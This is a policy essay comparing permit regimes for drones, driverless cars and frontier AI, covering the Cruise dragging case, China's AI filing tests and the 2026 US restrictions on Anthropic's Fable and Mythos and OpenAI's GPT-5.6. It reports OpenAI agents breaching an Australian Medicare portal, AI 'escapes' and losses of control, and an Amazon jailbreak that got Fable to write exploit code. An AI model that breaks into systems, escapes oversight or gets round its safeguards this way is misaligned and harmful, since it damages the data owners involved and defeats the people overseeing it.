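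Most small drones can fly for well under an hour, so an answer two days later might help with a fine or a prosecution but couldn't help an officer stop the flight. All seven police agencies that GAO asked thought relying on these agents would significantly delay their response. One large city's police department expected direct access to the registry once Remote ID became compulsory but didn't get it. The FAA planned to open the registry to about 6,000 of its own inspectors and technicians, but that wouldn't have given police answers in real time either.

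A police officer with a suitable receiver can sometimes find and talk to a drone's pilot without using the registry, because drones with built-in Remote ID broadcast the pilot's location and those with an add-on module broadcast the take-off point. But the FAA had given police no material on how to use the signal.

The FAA has since built DiSCVR, a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration and check whether it has permission to fly. The Department of Homeland Security has an agreement to use it. The Justice Department chose not to take part and has no direct access, although its officials had told GAO that Remote ID might help the FBI distinguish registered drones from those flown for criminal purposes.

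At a conference in Virginia in March 2026, the FAA showed state and local police an application for viewing registration data. GAO then marked its recommendation about helping police as implemented. This demonstration is weak evidence that officers across the country use the application. Homeland Security was also developing an app for police, which it had expected to finish by August 2025, but GAO still listed the related recommendation as open in 2026. The FAA spent years getting owners to register their drones and fit them with Remote ID before most police could make much use of either.

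### System cards and incident reports for AI

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, the safety tests the company ran and their results. Developers first published these voluntarily. California's SB 53 now requires a public report on each new frontier model, but developers still choose most of the tests.

A good system card lets outsiders check a company against its own promises. Critics did this with xAI's honesty score and OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. They could not have done so if the companies had written only that they took honesty and security seriously.

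System cards are much less useful for comparing companies. Developers define their own risk levels, so one company's "high" may not match another's. A card published on release day also can't cover what a model does afterwards, and a company may not publish one for a model it uses only internally.

Mandatory incident reports should cover those failures, but so far the public has learned less from them than from system cards. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, and its narrow definition of an incident left out the summer's escapes. Confidentiality lets a developer describe a security weakness to officials without revealing it to criminals, but outsiders can't tell whether officials have received a useful report or acted on it.

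If lawmakers widen the definition, they could easily repeat California's mistake with disengagements. The 80 losses of control that California's attorney general alleges are hard to interpret without a definition of the term and a count of how often OpenAI's agents ran. The rate would be 8% over 1,000 runs but 0.0008% over 10 million. A developer that monitors its agents closely will also find more losses of control than one that doesn't, just as a carmaker with better crash data reports more crashes. A useful report would need to state what the agent did, what it had access to, how the developer found out and how many comparable runs went normally.

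### The Medicare breach

News of an AI incident can be slow to reach the people it affects. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

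If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 30 June, its report would have been due by 15 July under SB 53's ordinary 15-day deadline, about seven weeks before the earliest date in September when the government could have learned of the breach. Under the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act, the report would have been due on 3 July. Either deadline would have given officials a chance to warn other agencies while OpenAI's agents were still running similar tests, and possibly before the attack on Hugging Face later that month.

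Neither deadline would have helped. RAISE wasn't yet in force, and SB 53 probably didn't cover the breach, because it requires a death or injury. SB 53's deadline also runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. NHTSA's crash order handles this better, since an outsider's unverified complaint is enough to start its five-day deadline. But even a prompt report under SB 53 would have gone to an emergency office in California, and the Australian government would have depended on that office or OpenAI to pass on the warning.

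## What permit powers changed for vehicles and drones

California's DMV has withdrawn permits from only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by GM, is by far the better documented, because regulators, prosecutors and the company's own lawyers all published accounts of what happened.

### Cruise's expansion in August 2023

Cruise needed two permits to charge for driverless rides, one from the DMV, which judged whether its cars could drive safely, and one from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulated it as a passenger carrier. In early August 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in parts of San Francisco and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to the commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023). It could already give free rides anywhere in the city at any hour, and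 in December 2022 it had asked the commission to let it charge for those too.

San Francisco objected. Between late May and the end of 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the commission to keep Cruise's cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in stages.

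Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that these were not proper grounds for a protest. *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains that, under the commission's procedures, a protest could not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections. The staff checked whether Cruise's application was complete and whether its plan for protecting passengers was reasonable. Cruise argued that how its cars drove was a matter for the DMV.

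The commission approved the request on 10 August by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The commission could have refused, but its test for approval largely did not cover the city's complaint.

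Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Mission Local (2023) reported that the DMV also reminded Cruise that the agency could suspend or revoke its permits. The cut was formally voluntary, but Cruise would have had much less reason to agree if the DMV could not have stopped it from operating.

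### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over would have been appropriate.

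In January 2024, Cruise released an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and GM had hired (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging unless someone asked.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they first received or saw the full video |
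|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The part showing the dragging did not play properly, and Cruise's written report left it out | 3 October, when Cruise sent a copy |
| California DMV | Cruise did not mention the dragging, and the two sides dispute which video it played | 13 October, after the DMV asked for it |
| Public Utilities Commission | Cruise telephoned but did not mention the dragging, and the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | 19 October, in reply to a formal request |
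| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Cruise played the full video several times, and officials asked why the car had moved again | 3 October |

The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the department learned of the second movement from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had disrupted it. The firm did not interview any regulators and couldn't establish from Cruise's computers which version the DMV had seen.

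Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found no proof that employees had set out to mislead anyone. It argued that Cruise would have been unlikely to send NHTSA the full video the same day if it had been trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. That is a reasonable argument against an organised cover-up, but colleagues recalled one person from the DMV meeting saying, in effect, that Cruise had "dodged a bullet". Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

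Cruise also had a request to expand its fleet pending with the DMV that month. A DMV official hinted on 16 October that the department wanted to close its inquiry into the crash first. The DMV's power to refuse the request did not make Cruise forthcoming. A pending request gives a company a strong reason to keep its regulator happy, but it also gives the company more to lose by volunteering bad news.

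### The loss of the permits

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. It said the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California DMV (2023) suspended the driverless testing permit in a separate order the same day, reasoning that the test cars might behave the same way around a pedestrian.

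Both suspensions took effect immediately, and requesting a hearing would not have delayed them. In Texas today, a company can keep driving for 20 days after the state decides to suspend it on safety grounds. The California suspensions had no end date and would last until Cruise satisfied the DMV that it had fixed the problems. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

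Three days later Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere, including in states whose regulators had not acted. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles and described a software change that would have kept the car still after the crash. Eleven employees connected with the briefings left, and in December Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

The fines came much later:

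- $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission in June 2024, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the maximum. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details.
- $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024, for two crash reports that left out the dragging.
- $500,000 to the Justice Department in November 2024, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

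Together these come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that GM had spent billions on. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage in each zip code, its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations, ticketed or not. Cruise had to supply this information only after it had filed misleading reports. Carmakers later objected to reporting much of the same information under AV STEP.

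Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The permit suspension probably contributed to that decision, since it ended Cruise's service in its main market, but GM was already losing a lot of money on Cruise.

Because Cruise needed a permit, California could stop its cars without first proving a defect in court. How much longer they would have run otherwise is unclear. NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October, and Cruise filed a recall only nine days after the suspension. But by then Cruise had lost its permits and the story had become a national scandal, so NHTSA acting alone might have taken longer to get a recall.

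### Pony.ai

The DMV's first suspension, of Pony.ai's driverless testing permit, attracted far less attention. It followed a crash in October 2021, when one of the company's driverless test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The car's driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier because a tiny rounding error caused a diagnostic check to falsely indicate that the car was in the wrong place.

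NHTSA dealt with the same fault through a recall of three vehicles. According to the California State Assembly, NHTSA accepted Pony.ai's software fix and saw no need to keep the cars off the road permanently. NHTSA looked at whether the company had corrected the defect, while the DMV could also consider whether a company that had missed the defect was ready to test without a driver.

In 2022 Pony.ai also lost its permit to test with safety drivers, because of traffic violations on those drivers' records. It got the permit back at the end of the year. The DMV could suspend Pony.ai with little effect on the public because the company was running a few test cars, whereas in August 2023 Cruise was running a taxi service with hundreds of cars.

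### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco in December 2016 and refused to apply for a permit. Because Uber had no permit to suspend, the California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars within a week. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them.

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The safety driver was looking at her phone.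 The board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

Uber left California, which required a permit for testing, but gave in and obtained one in March 2017. It still held that permit on the day its car killed someone in a state that required none. California required a trained test driver, insurance and crash reports. It did not require a second crew member, and its officials did not check how the software classified people crossing the road. Uber could lawfully have tested the same software in San Francisco the week of the crash, so the death is a weaker argument for permits than it looks.

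Where the first death happens also depends on mileage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Uber drove 2 million miles in Arizona and 20,000 in California, and that its cars were equally dangerous in both. The first death would then be 100 times as likely in Arizona, even if California's permit made no difference to safety. One crash isn't enough to distinguish the effect of mileage from the effect of the permit.

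A stricter permit might have prevented Herzberg's death. A reviewer who asked how Uber kept its drivers attentive could have found the weakness, and the board recommended that states examine such plans before testing begins. But Uber's move also shows that one state's permit can move a risk to another state without reducing it. Arizona's governor was also able to suspend Uber's testing eight days after the crash without a permit system.

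### Smaller sanctions in California

Until 2026 the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary robotaxi company, runs 100 taxis in California, and every few weeks one of them blocks a fire engine. Taking all 100 off the road would strand passengers and might put the company out of business, so officials would probably send a letter instead. Larkspur would know this, so the threat of suspension would give it little reason to fix a problem of that size.

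Waymo had a larger failure of this kind during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025. Its cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive. Waymo kept its permits and later updated its software.

The April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company without shutting it down. The department can cut the company's fleet, hours or territory, bar driving in some weather, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. According to the Assembly's paper, these powers resemble the deal the DMV negotiated with Cruise in 2023. The DMV can now impose such restrictions without the company's agreement.

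Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. But the notice carries no set penalty, and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report its own violations.

The rules also make companies do more before they get a permit. Previously there was no minimum mileage. The requirements now depend on the vehicle:

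| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Further miles without one, before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicles, including most robotaxis | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |

These thresholds will keep out a company that has barely tested its cars, but they would not have stopped Cruise. It had driven more than 5 million miles before the October crash, 50 times the total now required for a robotaxi.

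The safety case might have done more. It must cover at least 14 subjects, according to Inside Global Tech. Companies must also explain how a car brings itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. Cruise's car was trying to do that when it dragged the pedestrian, so a good reviewer could have asked how it would know that nobody was underneath. It is unclear whether anyone would have thought of that question before October 2023.

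The California DMV chose not to prescribe a single safety standard because the industry has several recognised approaches and no overarching one. Companies must instead explain which standards and methods they used. This avoids committing the state to a bad test, but it leaves much to officials' judgement, and the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that justifies a refusal. A company must also get new approval for seven kinds of change, including a change in its days of operation, so even a careful company will sometimes wait for permission to do something harmless.

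### What permission cost drone operators

The burden of permits is easier to judge for drones, because thousands of businesses applied for permission to fly them. Before 2014 the FAA barred almost all commercial drone flights. Section 333 of a 2012 aviation act let the agency approve some flights before it had written general rules, and businesses had to petition one by one. The FAA granted the first six exemptions to film and television companies in September 2014, about four months after they applied.

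The FAA sped up its work by approving similar petitions in batches. It had granted about 1,000 by August 2015 and more than 5,500 a year later. But exemption holders still needed a pilot licensed to fly crewed aircraft, even to photograph a house with a three-pound drone.

In August 2016 the FAA replaced most of this with a general rule, Part 107. A person who passed a written test and a security check could fly a drone under 55 pounds for business, in daylight and within sight, without seeking approval for each job. More than 20,000 people had the new certificate by the end of that year. Some had already been flying under exemptions, but the rush suggests the old process had kept out many others.

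Under Part 107, operators still had to apply for individual waivers for riskier flights, including those at night, over people or beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA aimed to decide within 90 days. In 2018 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had turned down 73% of waiver requests. Requests to fly beyond the pilot's sight failed most often. PrecisionHawk, a drone company that wanted looser rules, calculated in 2018 that 99% of about 1,200 such requests had failed, leaving about 12 approvals.

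Many applicants had not explained how they would avoid a collision, so the high refusal rate doesn't prove that the FAA was too strict. The inspector general also criticised the FAA for explaining its requirements poorly. Nobody knows how many of the refused flights would have ended in an accident, so it is impossible to tell whether refusing them did more good than harm.

Night flying is an exception, because the FAA eventually learned that individual approval was unnecessary for it. Most early waivers were for night flights, and the agency had received no reports of accidents under them when it proposed a general rule in 2019. Since 2021, pilots have been able to fly at night without a waiver if they take updated training and fit a visible light. Requiring waivers delayed many safe flights, but it also gave the FAA the evidence it needed to end the requirement.

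Automation reduced the delay for another kind of permission, which drone operators need to fly in controlled airspace. By October 2017 the FAA had received more than 20,000 of these requests since Part 107 began, and more than 6,000 were still waiting. LAANC, the automated system the FAA introduced that autumn, removed the wait for routine requests. It relies on height limits the FAA works out in advance, an approach that suits approving flights near a runway far better than approving new software.

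By the FAA's count, its approvals for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight also rose from about 1,200 in 2020 to nearly 27,000 in 2023. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule for these flights, Part 108, with two levels of permission. Smaller operations would need a permit, which for package delivery would cover up to 100 active drones. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and face closer oversight. The rule would combine licences for operators with self-certification by manufacturers, who would declare that their drones met accepted standards.

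President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish Part 108, its rule for flying drones beyond the operator's sight, within 240 days of 6 June 2025, or by early February 2026. The FAA instead reopened the proposal for comments in late January, and the rule was still not final when the comment period closed on 11 February. By then, businesses had been applying for individual permission under Part 107 to make such flights for more than nine years.

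### Whether any study isolates the effect of permits

No published study appears to have separated the effect of permits on safety or innovation from other differences between places. Of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021, 1,352 happened in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the Assembly's paper. These totals don't show how permits affect safety, because California, which has the strictest permits of the three, has also had much of the testing.

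Dividing crashes by mileage would help, but companies choose where to drive. A company might start in Phoenix because the roads are wide and the weather is dry, so its low crash rate there would be weak evidence about Arizona's rules. A permit's effects also cross state lines. If California makes a company fix its software, the company will probably install the fix in its Texas cars too, and comparing the two states would not show the benefit. Cruise's national pause after the California suspension is an extreme example.

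The effect on innovation is just as hard to measure. California's former ban on heavy driverless trucks very likely pushed some developers to Texas, which allowed them. But Texas also has long, straight freight routes and a lot of truck traffic, so some would have gone there anyway.

California's new sanctions could eventually provide better evidence. If the DMV restricts one company's evening service, researchers could compare how often its cars get stuck per mile before and after the restriction, and check the change against the change at other companies in the same city. The DMV restricts companies just after a bad month, when their figures would probably have improved anyway, so researchers would have to allow for that.

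## Government permission to release AI models in China and the United States

China has required approval for public AI services since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. No other large country has licensed AI for as long. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot, must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

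### How a Chinese service gets approval

The process has five main steps:

1. The company tests its own model and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, try out the model and ask for corrections.
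4. The CAC reviews the application nationally.
5. If the service passes, the CAC adds it to a public list, and the company must display the filing number.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept most of the approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, and a company must write at least 2,000 questions covering them. It then samples from its questions and its training data:

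| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test requires the model to answer at least 285 of 300 harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system. Without it, a company could pass the third test by making its model refuse any question that mentioned the government.

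Approval in China typically takes months. The pass marks are public, but the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that one company in Hangzhou failed the first time without a clear explanation. It passed on its second attempt after asking other companies what to change.

The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. If it kept adding about 31 a month, the total would have reached roughly 1,000 by December 2026. These figures count services rather than models. They exclude products that only connect to an approved model, because those products need just a simpler local registration. The CAC doesn't publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies give up, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate.

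Penalties are mostly warnings and suspensions. A draft of the 2023 rules included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version relies on penalties in other laws and lets officials suspend a service. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing suspended an AI writing tool for 15 days after it produced prohibited content. By June 2025, the CAC had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a national campaign, including some that had skipped the filing process.

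### What the Chinese review leaves out

The review mainly concerns content. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government or break up the country, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, breaches of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in specialised services.

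The 2024 document also tells companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. A model that handles political questions correctly could therefore pass even if it is very good at breaking into computers. The authorities may check for such abilities in other ways, but the published review doesn't require it.

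China's record shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services without halting its AI industry. It is much weaker evidence that licensing prevents catastrophes, because the review isn't designed to find the AI abilities that might cause one.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, sees China as a warning to the United States. It argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can demand concessions from developers whose revenue depends on approval. Those demands might begin with safety and extend to what a model may say. China's question lists show that a government can use vetting to control what models say, although the Chinese government wrote control of political speech into its rules from the start.

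### The June order

The American arrangement grew out of concern about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials then publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI".

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June didn't create one. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

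- A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered.
- It could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- It could work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer. The order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and the courts would have quickly blocked an attempt.

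### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic tested those safeguards with the US government and others in the weeks before the launch.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block every foreign national from both models, including people in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

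Reuters later obtained the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

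In its defence, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, blocking Fable did little to keep this particular technique from foreign spies. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, and the government may have had intelligence that it didn't share. Officials could also reasonably have worried that one jailbreak would lead to worse ones, since only Fable's safeguards kept its users from the abilities of Mythos.

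The government hasn't published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that Lutnick most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often done this for chip sales to China, but it had never used the power as broadly as in this order, which covers every foreigner, including those living in the United States. Companies can't challenge the department's decisions under the act through the usual statutory route for suing a federal agency, but they can still make constitutional claims.

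On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for a set of American organisations, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocked harmless coding requests more often too. According to Anthropic, Commerce's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extremely strong. The filter is therefore weak evidence that the shutdown made the public safer. Anthropic's promises to give officials earlier access to important models, and to supply staff and computing power for government tests, may turn out to be more useful.

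### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI met little political resistance when, on 22 June, it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivalled Mythos in ability. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) argued that this made it harder to tell what had triggered the action against Anthropic. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that February during a dispute over military uses of its models. A more innocent explanation is that a model open to the general public had been jailbroken, but the government could have settled the question by publishing its reasons.

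Later that week, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It sent officials the names of customers, and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). In its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called this a short-term step and the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The company said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" because the process kept the model from ordinary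 users and from people defending computer systems.

The Commerce Department's centre ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. On this account, the tests and meetings were also voluntary.

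### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of the contents. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the administration also did not disclose the tests or the starting date.

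The next day, officials discussed the document with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the business news service Yicai, gives the fullest account of the meeting. The White House confirmed that only companies at the meeting would see the details. Presidential advisers told them that, for now, the tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the framework was. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking how it judged models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

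Leaving out open-weight models makes the arrangement easier to run and spares small developers. But review before release matters most for these models, since officials can't take downloaded copies offline as they did with Fable.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that large companies had read the rules in a preview that mostly excluded open-source developers. Those companies can design their next models and launch plans around the tests, while a newcomer may not know that it needs to ask.

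The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed questions that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models it covered and whether a developer could share a covered model with foreign governments. By early December, Congress had not passed a licensing law, and the arrangement still depended on the June order, the secret framework and the possibility that Commerce would use export controls again.

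### Whether this is de facto licensing

The administration can reasonably argue that it has not imposed licensing. The order's text disclaims licensing, no rule requires developers to submit models, and OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary. The government has never announced that it refused a release. OpenAI might have delayed for its own reasons, since it planned to have people spend two more weeks attacking the model's safeguards anyway.

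Critics answer that companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It quotes Altman's own announcement of GPT-5.6, which began "Bad news" and explained that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. No single step amounted to licensing, the think tank argues, but together they did. (Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they aren't independent support for the label.)

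Criticism also comes from outside the left. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who proposed private certification for AI developers, said publicly that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on government power. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that the order had really set up involuntary preapproval from the start.

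Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how the scheme's design can push companies to take part even without a threat. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer can learn the answer only by approaching the government. Developers that take part also help choose who gets early access, which is valuable to them and their customers. They may also hope that cooperating now will prevent stricter rules later. These are incentives rather than penalties, so on their own they would make the scheme a well-designed voluntary one.

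A government request amounts to licensing only if a threat backs it, and the evidence for a threat is good but circumstantial. Two weeks after the government forced a competitor's main product offline, OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request, then waited for more tests before the full launch. This closely fits the definition of de facto licensing, whatever the White House calls it. A developer could settle whether there is a threat by declining a request and releasing its model anyway, but none is known to have tried.

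The label fits June and July better than the months since. The framework might have turned an improvised veto into a routine, voluntary test, or it might have made the veto permanent. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what happens to a model that does badly on the test.

The arrangement gives companies less certainty than a licence, which they can usually rely on until the regulator shows a reason to withdraw it. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch and still lost the model three days after releasing it.

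### What a licensing statute would add

California's permits for self-driving cars show what a published licensing system looks like, and China's filing system falls somewhere between it and the American arrangement for AI:

| | California's vehicle permits | China's AI filing | US arrangement for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published, though "unreasonable risk" is undefined | Published pass marks, but officials also run their own tests | Classified test and unpublished framework |
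| Reasons | Suspension orders state them | Sometimes unclear to the company | Few details in the 12 June letter |
| Deadlines | 30 business days to say whether an application is incomplete | Months in practice | Up to 30 days of access, with no known deadline for a decision |
| Appeal | A hearing | General administrative law only | The order creates no enforceable rights |

A statute could let the government suspend a model only when a jailbreak gives attackers substantially more help than they could get from other public models. Under such a statute, Commerce would have had to show Anthropic the Amazon report and explain why the jailbreak met that test. Anthropic could have replied that Haiku 4.5 produced the same code, and a judge with access to classified evidence could have decided who was right. Under the June order, Anthropic's answer may have been correct but irrelevant, because nobody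 outside the government knew what the test was.

Such criteria are feasible. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The company is drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A regulator would need to check the scores itself, because a developer has an interest in rating jailbreaks of its own models as minor.

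Some secrecy may be justified. If the government published the exact hacking tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities officials feared most. But a statute could keep the test questions secret while publishing the standard, the procedure and the time limits. Officials may also need to act within hours, so the statute could include the short emergency suspension that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

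Published rules would also limit favouritism. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, but it worries that a president with unreviewable power could hold back one company's model while letting a rival release a similar one, or give a friendly political party early access before an election. It has no evidence that either has happened. The government's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June raises the possibility of favouritism, but without published reasons neither company could prove that it had been treated fairly or unfairly.

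Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for legislation, because the next president could undo an executive measure as easily as the current one made it.

### Models that never leave the company

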